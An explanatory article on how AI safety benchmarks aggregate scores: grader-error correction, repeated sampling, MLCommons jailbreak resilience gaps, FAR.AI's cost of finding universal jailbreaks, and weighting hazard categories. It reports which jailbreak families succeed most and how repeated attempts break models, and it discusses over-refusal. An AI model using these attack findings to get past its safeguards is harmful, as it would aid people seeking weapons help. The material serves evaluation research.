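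1. Sort the test responses into groups, such as weapons requests in Hindi that use role-play.
2. Have people label a random sample from each group.
3. Calculate the false-safe and false-violating rates for each group, and use them to correct its failure rate.
4. Have people label a fresh sample, and check that the corrected rate matches the share of failures they find.

The last step would expose a problem like the one in the MLCommons figures, where rates from one set of responses don't fit another.

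Reusing the grader's error rates from one model to correct another model's score saves labels, but it can make a comparison less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) traces this risk to the correction's denominator, 1 − false-safe rate − false-violating rate. For the MLCommons grader the denominator is 0.457, so any error in the numerator more than doubles. In Fiedler's simulations, when the grader was much better at judging one model than the other, a shared correction gave less accurate comparisons than the raw labels. On real exam questions, where the grader marked answers right or wrong, a shared correction favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

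Fiedler found another method, called PPI++, more stable. It starts with the failure rate that human labelers found in a sample of the model's own responses. It then adds the difference between the grader's rate on the whole test and its rate on that sample, multiplied by a factor chosen to reduce noise. A weak grader then adds little information but distorts the estimate less. PPI++ needs a new set of human labels for every model.

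Some graders give the probability that a response is violating instead of a yes or no. Such a grader is calibrated if, among all the responses it rates at 10%, about 10% are violating. A grader can be calibrated overall but badly miscalibrated in an important category. Suppose it gives a 10% rating to 900 responses on offensive language and 100 on weapons, and 50 in each category are violating. Overall, 100 of the 1,000 are violating, as predicted, but the true share is 5.6% for offensive language and 50% for weapons. The grader's overestimate for offensive language compensates for its underestimate for weapons.

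Multicalibration rules this out. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced the idea in *Multicalibration* (2018), as a way to make predictions fair to many overlapping groups of people. Let f(x) be the predicted probability that response x is violating, and let y be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. For every group S in a chosen collection, and every predicted value v, the predictor must satisfy:

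|E[y | x is in S and f(x) = v] − v| ≤ α

E[...] is the average of y over the responses that meet the condition, and α is the largest error the testers will accept. The original definition also allows exceptions for a small fraction of each group. The groups can overlap, so one response can count towards weapons, Hindi and role-play at once. A weaker check, multiaccuracy, compares only the average predicted and observed failure rates in each group.

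A multicalibration algorithm looks for a group and a predicted value where the error exceeds α, shifts those predictions towards the observed rate, and repeats until it finds no more. In the example, it would raise the weapons predictions from 10% towards 50%. The guarantee covers only the groups the testers chose, and the algorithm can detect an error in a group only if that group has enough human labels.

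### The cost in human labels

The number of labels needed to measure an error rate q to within d, with 95% confidence, is about:

n = 1.96² × q × (1 − q) / d²

Measuring a false-safe rate of about 20% to within 5 percentage points requires 246 violating responses. Doing this for each of twelve hazards requires about 3,000, and for every combination of twelve hazards, ten languages and ten attack types, about 295,000. Timm and colleagues had 60 violating responses on biology, which is why the interval for that category spans 23 percentage points. The grader raised no false alarms on the safe biology responses, but there were only 20 of them, so its false-violating rate could be as high as 16%.

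Finding violating responses also takes a lot of work. If 1% of a model's responses in a category are violating, people would have to read about 24,600 randomly chosen responses to find 246. Testers can find them faster by reading only flagged responses or by taking responses from a weaker model. But flagged responses don't include the violations the grader missed, and a weaker model may fail in ways that are easier to spot.

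Testers can use fewer labels if they decide which grader error matters more. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide labels between measuring false alarms and measuring missed failures so that the final confidence interval is as narrow as possible. When failures are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms, so most labels should go to safe responses. Testers can also concentrate labels on a few severe categories, such as biological weapons.

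### From test prompts to real use

Even a perfectly corrected failure rate still needs adjusting for how often people send such requests, as in the earlier example of daily weapons requests. Yu and colleagues make that adjustment for four categories of harm, to estimate how often users would see each kind of failure:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in the category

The calculation uses refusal rates for 20 models from the AIR 2024 benchmark and request shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, it goes as follows.

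| Category | Share of real requests | Failure rate on the benchmark | Implied failures among all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 50.0% | 2.97% |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 51.1% | 0.40% |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 31.8% | 0.045% |
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 18.9% | 0.009% |

GPT-4o fails about equally often on sexual content and on violence, but users would encounter the failures on sexual content seven times as often. Across the models, the gap between these two categories is roughly tenfold.

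In their main text, Yu and colleagues describe this as a tenfold difference between systems with similar scores, but their table doesn't show one. Within each category, every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same share of requests, so the models' ranking doesn't change. Adding up the four categories separates some models with similar scores, but by less than tenfold. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, for example, have overall refusal rates of 84.7% and 84.4%, and their implied failures are 1.2% and 2.0% of requests. Across all 20 models, the highest total is only about four times the lowest.

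The totals can still change an overall ranking. Llama 3 8B refuses less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro across the benchmark (70.9% against 82.8%), but it has fewer implied failures (1.4% against 2.0%) because it refuses more requests for sexual content.

These figures are rough because WildChat's users may not resemble those of another product, and real requests may be easier or harder to refuse than the benchmark's. Labeling errors can also distort small request shares. A classifier that wrongly put one in 2,000 ordinary messages under self-harm would produce a share of 0.05% even if nobody had asked about it.

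Exposure also leaves out severity. For GPT-4o, the implied failures on sexual content are about 310 times as common as those on self-harm, so the two categories would have equal expected harm only if the average self-harm failure were about 310 times as severe.

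## Averaging over attempts and attack methods

Most safety tests send each prompt once, but someone who gets a refusal can ask again. If a model's per-prompt failure probability is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is the chance that one response is unsafe, the chance that all k responses are safe is (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, the chance of at least one unsafe response is about 10% in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred.

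Suppose Models E and F each take a test of 100 prompts, and both have a mean failure rate of 1%. Model E fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while Model F always fails on one prompt and never on the other 99. After 100 attempts per prompt, Model E will have failed at least once on about 63 prompts, and Model F will have failed on one. After 1,000 attempts per prompt, Model E will have failed at least once on practically all of them, and Model F will still have failed on only one.

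If each request is sent only once and one fails, the result doesn't distinguish these models. Repeating the test would help, because Model F would fail on the same prompt and Model E probably wouldn't. Model F has a single flaw, which the developer may be able to fix easily once someone finds it, but until it is fixed, anyone who knows the prompt gets an answer immediately. Model E will eventually answer any of the hundred requests if someone keeps asking.

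The mean failure rate is still 1% for both models after 1,000 attempts, because repetition makes the estimate more precise but doesn't raise it on average. The share of prompts with at least one failure does rise with more attempts. For a given mean, it rises fastest when every prompt has the same failure probability, as with Model E. Putting a model's mean failure rate into the formula therefore gives the highest possible share, and the true share is lower if some prompts are riskier than others.

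### Any attempt or every attempt

Testers can count an attack as successful if it works in any of k attempts or only if it works in all k. If each attempt independently works with probability p, the chance that all k work is p^k. An attack that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of working at least once in ten attempts and a 0.1% chance of working all ten times, so a report could give either number for the same attack.

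Someone who wants weapons instructions, and can recognise good ones, needs only one attempt to succeed. An attack's reliability matters more when the attacker gets a single chance, for instance against a software agent that reads a malicious message once. A developer who wants a model to stay safe through all k attempts has to look at the chance that any of them succeeds.

Timm and colleagues sent each of 360 harmful requests ten times to four leading models, without a jailbreak, and counted a request as a failure if any of the ten responses was violating. Grok 4.5 failed on 15 requests (4.2%), GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro on one each, and Claude Fable 5 on none. Grok's failure rate per response could be anywhere from 0.4%, if each of the 15 requests drew one violating response, to 4.2%, if each drew ten. Half of the 360 requests had an obvious harmful purpose, and all 17 failures came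 from the other half, which were technical requests that didn't state a harmful purpose.

### What repeated sampling finds

Engineers run electronics under heat or vibration to reveal weaknesses early. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts this method to language models. Broadwater gave four models the same 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR 2024 benchmark.

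A shallow test collected three responses to each prompt. It scored a safe response 1, one that didn't clearly refuse a harmful request 0.5, and a harmful or incoherent one 0. A deeper test collected 100 responses to each prompt. Both used a temperature of zero, a setting that is meant to make a model choose the most likely word at each step, though responses can still vary a little.

| | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
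|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the shallow test | 0.978 | 0.989 | |
| Failure rate in the deeper test, harmful responses only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also counting responses without a clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also counting gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Broadwater concludes that models with similar scores in a shallow test can have very different failure rates under repeated use. The failure rates do differ, but repetition can't be the reason, because it doesn't change the expected mean. Scoring the deeper test's labels with the shallow test's point values gives Gemma about 0.876 and GPT-OSS about 0.924. Gemma scored 0.978 in the shallow test, and that drop is too large to be chance, so the two tests probably differed in some other way, such as how the grader applied its rules.

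The shallow scores were also less similar than they look. Gemma fell 0.022 short of a perfect score, twice GPT-OSS's shortfall of 0.011. That ratio is not far from the 2.5 in the last row. Much of the apparent similarity comes from reporting how often the models were safe instead of how often they failed.

The ratio depends even more on what counts as a failure. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its responses and Gemma in none, but Gemma gave far more responses that neither refused nor provided direct harmful help. Depending on which of these a developer counts as failures, Gemma fails 2.5 or 11 times as often as GPT-OSS.

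For all four models, the added repetition in the deeper test did reveal failures on a larger share of prompts. Broadwater's estimates settled after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt. At the prices of the time, 50 responses to each of 225 prompts cost about $0.95 per model, compared with $0.06 for three responses per prompt. When Broadwater raised the temperature from 0 to 0.8, making responses more random, GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% to 3%, and the other models' rates changed little.

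With enough attempts, some models fail on almost every prompt. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, took 100 harmful requests from each of four public benchmarks and sent them repeatedly to four small, older open models. Across the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, an average of 45% of requests produced at least one violating response in 16 attempts, and 70% did in 64. In 1,024 attempts, the share was between 73% and 100%. The results for one benchmark, AdvBench, were:

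| Attempts per request | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9% | 29% | 49% | 26% |
| 64 | 18% | 67% | 75% | 60% |
| 1,024 | 73% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

Llama-2-13B looks much safer than Qwen2.5-7B at 16 attempts, but the two are practically the same at 1,024. A developer comparing them would have to estimate how many attempts a determined user is likely to make.

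The table also shows that some requests are much riskier than others. If Llama-2-7B were equally likely to fail on every request, a 9% failure rate after 16 attempts would imply 31% after 64 and 99.8% after 1,024. The actual rates were 18% and 73%, so many of the requests must have been far less likely to make the model fail than the average suggests.

Some of the failures reported at 1,024 attempts may be false alarms, which add up over many attempts as they do with the Best-of-N attack. Even if the model never failed, a grader that wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000 would report a failure on 64% of requests. Reviewers could check that a request was correctly counted as a failure by confirming one real failure.

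### How attacks change the average

People can also change the wording of a request instead of repeating it. MLCommons' jailbreak test measures how much this raises a model's failure rate. Maple and colleagues describe version 1.0, which uses 264 prompts, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories. They sent each prompt to eight open-weight models as written, then again after applying twelve known jailbreak methods. They left one method out of the results because the grader couldn't handle it properly.

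The difference between the two failure rates is the Resilience Gap, which MLCommons introduced in the test's first version in 2025. A positive gap means that the model failed more often under attack. Across all models, hazards and attacks, the failure rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The categories differed widely:

| Hazard category | Gap (percentage points) | Failure rate without attack | Failure rate under attack |
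|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29% | 16.87% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46% | 19.74% |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
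| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| Overall | 7.57 | 11.08% | 18.65% |

The attacks made failures about 1.7 times as common overall, but almost five times as common for weapons and more than ten times as common for violent crimes. The mean gap is only half the gap for those two categories because it also includes small gaps for privacy and self-harm and a negative gap for sexual content.

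Maple and colleagues think the gaps are largest where models refuse plain requests most reliably, because an attack has more refusals to overturn. They also point out that a category's failure rate has less room to rise if it is already high.

Grader error could produce part of the same pattern. Without attacks, the categories' failure rates range from about 2% to 20%, but under attack they are all between 15% and 23%. Jailbreaks produce odd-looking responses in every category. If the grader wrongly flagged a similar share of these responses in each category, the measured rates would converge even if the true rates did not.

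The rates without an attack come from small samples. With 24 prompts and eight models, each category has 192 responses, so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three violating responses, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 4.5%. Even at the top of that range, the gap would be about 12 points, so the small sample alone doesn't explain it. Reviewers also preferred short, direct requests that would work with many different attacks, so the prompts were not a random selection.

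### Models that failed less under attack

The published mean gap of 7.57 points also combines very different models. The three smaller ones had a mean gap of about 21 points. Since all eight models received the same prompts, the other five must have averaged about −0.5.

Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning that they failed less often under attack than on plain requests. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. Maple and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the negative gaps and say their data can't decide between them:

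- The model recognised the attack and refused.
- The model didn't understand the altered request, so its answer was harmless.
- The model gave a harmful answer in an unusual form that the grader couldn't read.

Three different causes would lower the mean gap in the same way. The model may recognise attacks, which makes it safer, at least against those attacks. It may have failed to understand the request, in which case it may become less safe as it gets better at following complicated instructions. Or the grader may have missed harmful answers, in which case the model was no safer.

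The mean also cannot show whether models have improved since the first version of the test, where the gap for text was 19.8 points, because the two versions used different models, prompts, attacks and graders. The smaller models in version 1.0 have about the same gap as the models in the first version, and Maple and colleagues treat even the difference between small and large models as preliminary.

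One of the smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B, may have been at an unfair disadvantage. The team had used it to help choose the attacks' settings, and one attack used it to generate prompts. They discovered the overlap after the test and kept both the model and the attack.

### The average attack and the best attack

The 18.65% failure rate is an average over eleven attacks, most of which a competent attacker would soon stop using. Role-play and template attacks produced violating responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put a request inside a fixed structure did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encoding tricks, direct overrides and small changes to the text ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%.

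An attacker who knows this will choose from the first two groups, so the best group's 35.7% is a better guide to their chances than the mean. Someone who tries every attack on a request will do at least as well. If each attack had an independent 18.65% chance of working, at least one of the eleven would work about 90% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because when one attack fails on a request, similar ones are likely to fail too.

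Adding weak attacks to a test lowers the average failure rate without making any model safer. If MLCommons added eleven attacks that never worked, the failure rate under attack would halve to 9.3%, but the original eleven would work as well as before. Removing attacks that have stopped working would raise the average, also without changing the models. Comparisons between models are more reliable when all the models face the same attacks, but one model can still have a lower average than another and do worse against the attack that matters most.

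How models rank on safety can also depend on whether an attacker sends one message or has a conversation. Conley and Chang (2026), researchers at Cisco, tested 15 proprietary models with about 30,000 single prompts and 7,000 attacks spread over several messages. The two methods ranked the models differently and exposed different weaknesses. Pooling all the attempts into one attack success rate would hide these differences, and the result would mostly reflect the single prompts because there were so many more of them.

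### The cost of finding one attack that works

FAR.AI's security leaderboard, launched in July 2026, measures how much an attacker would have to spend to find one reliable jailbreak. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced tester chose the combinations for another 500. The team tried all 1,500 on four models, each its developer's flagship at the time.

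An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the 72 test requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than four. The team then tried the remaining attacks on 24 more requests, and used the full set only for those that still worked at least half the time.

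| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | more than $14,000 | more than $14,000 |

Only 6.3% of the random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, but an attacker who pays $58 to find one can reuse it on most requests in the same domain. An average over attacks also depends heavily on who picked them. Of the expert-chosen attacks, 77% were universal against Grok and 46% against Gemini.

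The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had already found. For Grok and Gemini, random and expert-chosen attacks worked best in the same domains (a rank correlation of 0.93). Random testing is therefore useful because it can show developers where to look, even if it understates how often a skilled attacker would succeed.

### What the dollar figures mean

The average cost is the team's total spending on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would pay to find the first one and then stop:

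cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one succeeds × attempts per attack

One method adjusts the number of attacks for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea give an attacker fewer real options than ten different ideas. By this method, finding a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons costs $102 for Grok and $307 for Gemini, and finding one for cyberattacks costs $206 for Grok and $581 for Gemini. The simple average for Grok on cyberattacks is $24, so the two methods' estimates differ almost ninefold.

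The headline figure of $58 also hides a difference between domains. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok in every domain tested. The technical report supports only the narrower claim that $58 buys an attack that is universal in at least one domain. Neither the random nor the expert-chosen attacks included a universal jailbreak for Grok on biological weapons, and the estimated cost of one is above $14,200, as it is for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

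That $14,200 is a statistical lower bound, not a price at which anyone broke the model. Every model that the random search failed to break gets the same figure, so it can't show which of them is stronger. The announcement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The figure also covers only attacks that someone could build with FAR.AI's toolkit. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be more powerful.

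The costs depend on the attacker's strategy. If the attacker skips the quick first check and tests every attack in full, the median cost across domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues varied this and several other assumptions, and Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, so the ranking is more reliable than the cost estimates. But the first term in the formula is the price per attempt, so a developer that halved its prices would halve the estimated cost of an attack without weakening its safeguards.

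The 75% threshold can conceal severe failures too. An attack that works on 70% of requests about chemical weapons doesn't count as a universal jailbreak, and neither does one that works every time on the most dangerous request but no others. Timm and colleagues chose a high threshold to keep a few ambiguous requests from affecting the result and to measure attacks that someone could reuse. A developer worried about one particular weapon would need the results for requests about that weapon.

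### The chance of a break in one attempt

Gray Swan instead reports the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds, with separate results for chemical and biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, the chance is 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance for chemical weapons is 1.4%. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 12 attempts on Gemini and 50 on Astra.

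Real attempts are unlikely to be so uniform. Participants in Gray Swan's contest made an average of about 1,260 attempts each. If everyone had made that many, and every attempt had the contest's average 2.8% chance of success, practically all of them would have broken a model. Only 26% did, and those people averaged 133 successes each.

This may be partly because most participants gave up early. With a 2.8% chance per attempt, about a quarter of people would succeed within ten attempts. Skill probably matters too, and so does the choice of target, since the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The contest totals aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. If skill accounts for much of the difference, the 2.8% average understates the risk from the most skilled participants.

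## Averaging across hazard categories and benchmarks

A single score also has to combine different kinds of harm. Besides the pooled average and the category average, testers can use the geometric mean, which multiplies the categories' scores instead of adding them, or the minimum, which is the worst category's score.

Let rₖ be the pass rate in category k, nₖ the number of responses in it, and wₖ its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The four methods are:

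- pooled average = Σ nₖrₖ / Σ nₖ
- weighted category average = Σ wₖrₖ
- geometric mean = Π rₖ^wₖ
- minimum = the smallest rₖ

Model B, the one that gave weapons instructions, has pass rates of 100% on offensive language and 90% on weapons. Its pooled average is 99.0%, its equally weighted category average is 95.0%, its geometric mean is 94.9%, and its minimum is 90.0%. The formulas use pass rates because the geometric mean of failure rates is zero if any category has no failures. Model B's failure rates are 0% and 10%, so their geometric mean is zero, the same as for a model that never failed.

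The pooled average weights each category by its share of the prompts. A tester who writes 900 prompts on offensive language and 100 on weapons, perhaps because weapons prompts need an expert, has given offensive language nine times the weight of weapons without deciding to.

### Weights as exchange rates

In a linear average, weights act as exchange rates between categories, although people usually choose them to show how important each category is. If the pass rate in category j falls by one percentage point, the average falls by wⱼ points, and a rise of wⱼ/wₖ points in category k cancels the loss. Economists and statisticians have long made this point about indexes that rank countries, and the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers it.

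In Model B's pooled average, a gain of one point on offensive language therefore makes up for a loss of nine points on weapons. Suppose a tester thinks weapons are three times as important as offensive language and sets the weights at 0.75 and 0.25. The average then stays the same if the model fails on one more of every hundred weapons prompts and three fewer of every hundred offensive-language prompts. The tester may never have meant to accept that trade, and a larger weight on weapons would only change how many fewer offensive-language failures make up for each additional weapons failure.

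With the geometric mean, the trade-off between categories depends on the model's current pass rates. One point in category j is worth (wⱼ/rⱼ) / (wₖ/rₖ) points in category k, where w is a category's weight and r is its pass rate. If the weights are equal and the pass rates are 40% and 96%, a point in the weaker category is worth 2.4 points in the stronger one. If the pass rates are 90% and 99%, it is worth only 1.1. The geometric mean therefore hardly differs from an ordinary average when pass rates are high, as they usually are in safety tests.

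Higher scores in other categories can't raise the minimum, so they can't offset the worst one. But the minimum also doesn't reflect how well a model does in those categories, so a model that fails 10% of the time on weapons alone ties with one that fails 10% of the time in every category. The worst-share average falls between the minimum and the category average.

### HELM Safety in November 2025

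HELM Safety gives five tests equal weight. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report on AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, includes HELM Safety results and gives the companies letter grades. The institute retrieved scores for six then-current models on 3 November 2025. The first three columns below come from the report's table of those scores, and the last two are derived from them.

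| Model | HarmBench | Range on the other four tests | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
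| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.91 although it scored only 0.65 on HarmBench, the test of harmful requests and attacks. The other four tests are nearly saturated, meaning that almost every model gets close to full marks, and they lift the mean. Even with a HarmBench score of zero, Gemini would have averaged 0.78. Grok 4 averaged 0.84 with 0.40 on HarmBench. (A score of 0.40 doesn't mean that exactly 40% of the responses were safe, because HELM averages two model graders' ratings on a five-point scale.)

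Using the geometric mean instead of the average barely helps. It lowers Gemini's score from 0.91 to 0.90 and Grok's from 0.84 to 0.80. For a model with full marks on four tests, the geometric mean falls far below the average only when the fifth score is close to zero. If the fifth score is 0.40, the geometric mean is 0.83 and the average is 0.88. If it is 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.40 and the average is 0.80.

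The average ranks the six models almost exactly as HarmBench does. Only Gemini and Llama, which are practically tied, change places. The models differ so little on the other tests that HarmBench determines the order, even though it has only a fifth of the weight. Someone who only wants to know which model did better loses little by using the average. But a reader who wants to know how safe a model is sees a gap of 0.14 between GPT-5 and Grok 4, when the gap on HarmBench is 0.58.

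### Measuring the distance from a perfect score

Libra-Leaderboard ranks models with a formula that its designers chose to limit compensation. As Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, explain, it combines a safety score x and a capability score y, both between 0 and 1, by measuring how far the model is from the ideal point where both equal 1:

score = 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

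Squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than two small ones with the same total. A model with 0.9 on safety and 0.5 on capability has the same ordinary average, 0.70, as a model with 0.7 on both. Libra's formula gives the first model 0.64 and the second 0.70. Li and colleagues rejected the root mean square of the two scores, which would give the first model 0.73, because it rewards imbalance.

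The leaderboard uses this formula only to combine safety with capability. Within safety, Li and colleagues report a plain average over 57 datasets, so a strong result on one can still hide a weak result on another. In the first release, Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest safety average of the 26 models, 0.90, but scored 0.25 on a test of whether attackers can extract a model's hidden instructions. GPT-4o averaged 0.88 but scored 0.85 on that test.

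Nothing prevents testers from applying the formula to hazard categories. On the five HELM tests from November 2025, it would give Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.84 and Grok 4 0.73, well below their averages but still well above their HarmBench scores. If a model has a shortfall of d in one of K categories and none in the others, the average falls by d/K, Libra's score by d/√K and the minimum by d. Failing 10% of weapons prompts in a test with twelve categories would produce these scores:

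| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Category average, equal weights | 99.2% |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 99.1% |
| Distance from a perfect score | 97.1% |
| Minimum | 90.0% |

Adding easy categories raises the first three scores without making the model safer. With 48 categories instead of 12, the distance formula would give 98.6%.

### The 2026 figures

The Summer 2026 edition of the Index includes HELM Safety scores that the Future of Life Institute retrieved on 31 May 2026. The leading developers have released newer models since then.

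| Model | Average | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
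| GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Most HarmBench scores are much higher than in 2025, and the weak results are now on other tests. GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have nearly the same average but different weaknesses. GLM is weakest on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that resemble them. DeepSeek does well on XSTest but scores only 0.49 on BBQ, which tests for social bias, and 0.68 on HarmBench.

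Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 both have a published average of 0.87, but the two averages don't cover the same tests. Gemini's is the mean of four scores and omits its 0.00 on BBQ, which would lower the average to 0.70. Omitting that score may well be right. BBQ questions have three possible answers, so even random guessing would get about a third of them right. The scoring counts only exact matches, so Gemini probably gave its answers in a form that the scoring didn't recognise. But a reader comparing the two averages can't see that one of them omits a test. Taking the geometric mean of all five scores would be worse, because a single formatting fault would reduce the overall score to zero.

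The Index also reports an average of 0.77 for Gemini on AIR 2024, although Gemini's scores in the four main risk areas range from 0.81 to 0.85. A weighted average cannot be lower than every score it combines, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or cover a different set of prompts.

### Twenty models and ten policies

In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025), each of the best models had a fairly good average but a very weak category. Contreras wrote ten safety policies, such as "Do not provide medical, psychological, legal, or financial advice" without a disclaimer. An automated tool turned each policy into 25 prompts and graded the models' answers as safe or unsafe. Contreras then dropped 24 prompts that the tool had graded inconsistently.

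The models' averages ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. The six best models all averaged above 83%, but none gave safe answers to more than half of the prompts on privacy and impersonation. Claude Haiku 3.5, which had the highest average, came closest with 45.5%. Across all 20 models, the average was 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. A table of model averages therefore leaves out the 71-point difference between categories, which is larger than the 34-point difference between models.

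Part of the low score comes from how Contreras defined a failure. The policy forbids writing anything falsely attributed to a real person, and Contreras acknowledges that developers may regard some impersonation of public figures as satire. Contreras also works for the company that makes the tool. The same AI model wrote the prompts and graded the responses, though a human rater who checked 226 responses agreed with 93% of the labels.

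The study also shows why testers hesitate to rank models by their lowest category score. Grok 3 ranked thirteenth by average, at 68.7%, but its lowest category score of 40.9% would have tied for second. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked second by average, with a lowest score of 31.8%. In a category with 22 prompts, such as privacy or impersonation, those two lowest scores would correspond to nine and seven safe answers. The lowest score also tends to fall as testers add small categories. A model with a true pass rate of 90% in ten categories, each tested with 22 prompts, would typically score about 82% in its worst category by chance.

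### What eight benchmarks have in common

An average over several benchmarks makes most sense if they all measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, in work that the UK AI Security Institute published in August 2026, tested this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers:

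P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, and b and a are the prompt's difficulty and discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. When θ equals b, the chance of passing is 50%.

The team sent 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks to as many as 192 models, once each, and estimated each model's ability on every benchmark. Using the 134 models with complete results, they then looked for factors, underlying traits that would explain why doing well on one benchmark goes with doing well, or badly, on another. One factor explained 47% of the differences between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

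| Factor | Benchmarks | Type of grader |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Specialised scoring models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Phrase matching |

OR-Bench-Hard gives credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that scored well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to score badly on it, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.

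A plain average of the eight benchmarks counts refusal strictness several times. If a model became more cautious and gained ten points on each of the three refusal tests while losing ten on OR-Bench-Hard, its average would rise by 2.5 points. It would look safer, although it might only be refusing more requests of every kind. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting each ability separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

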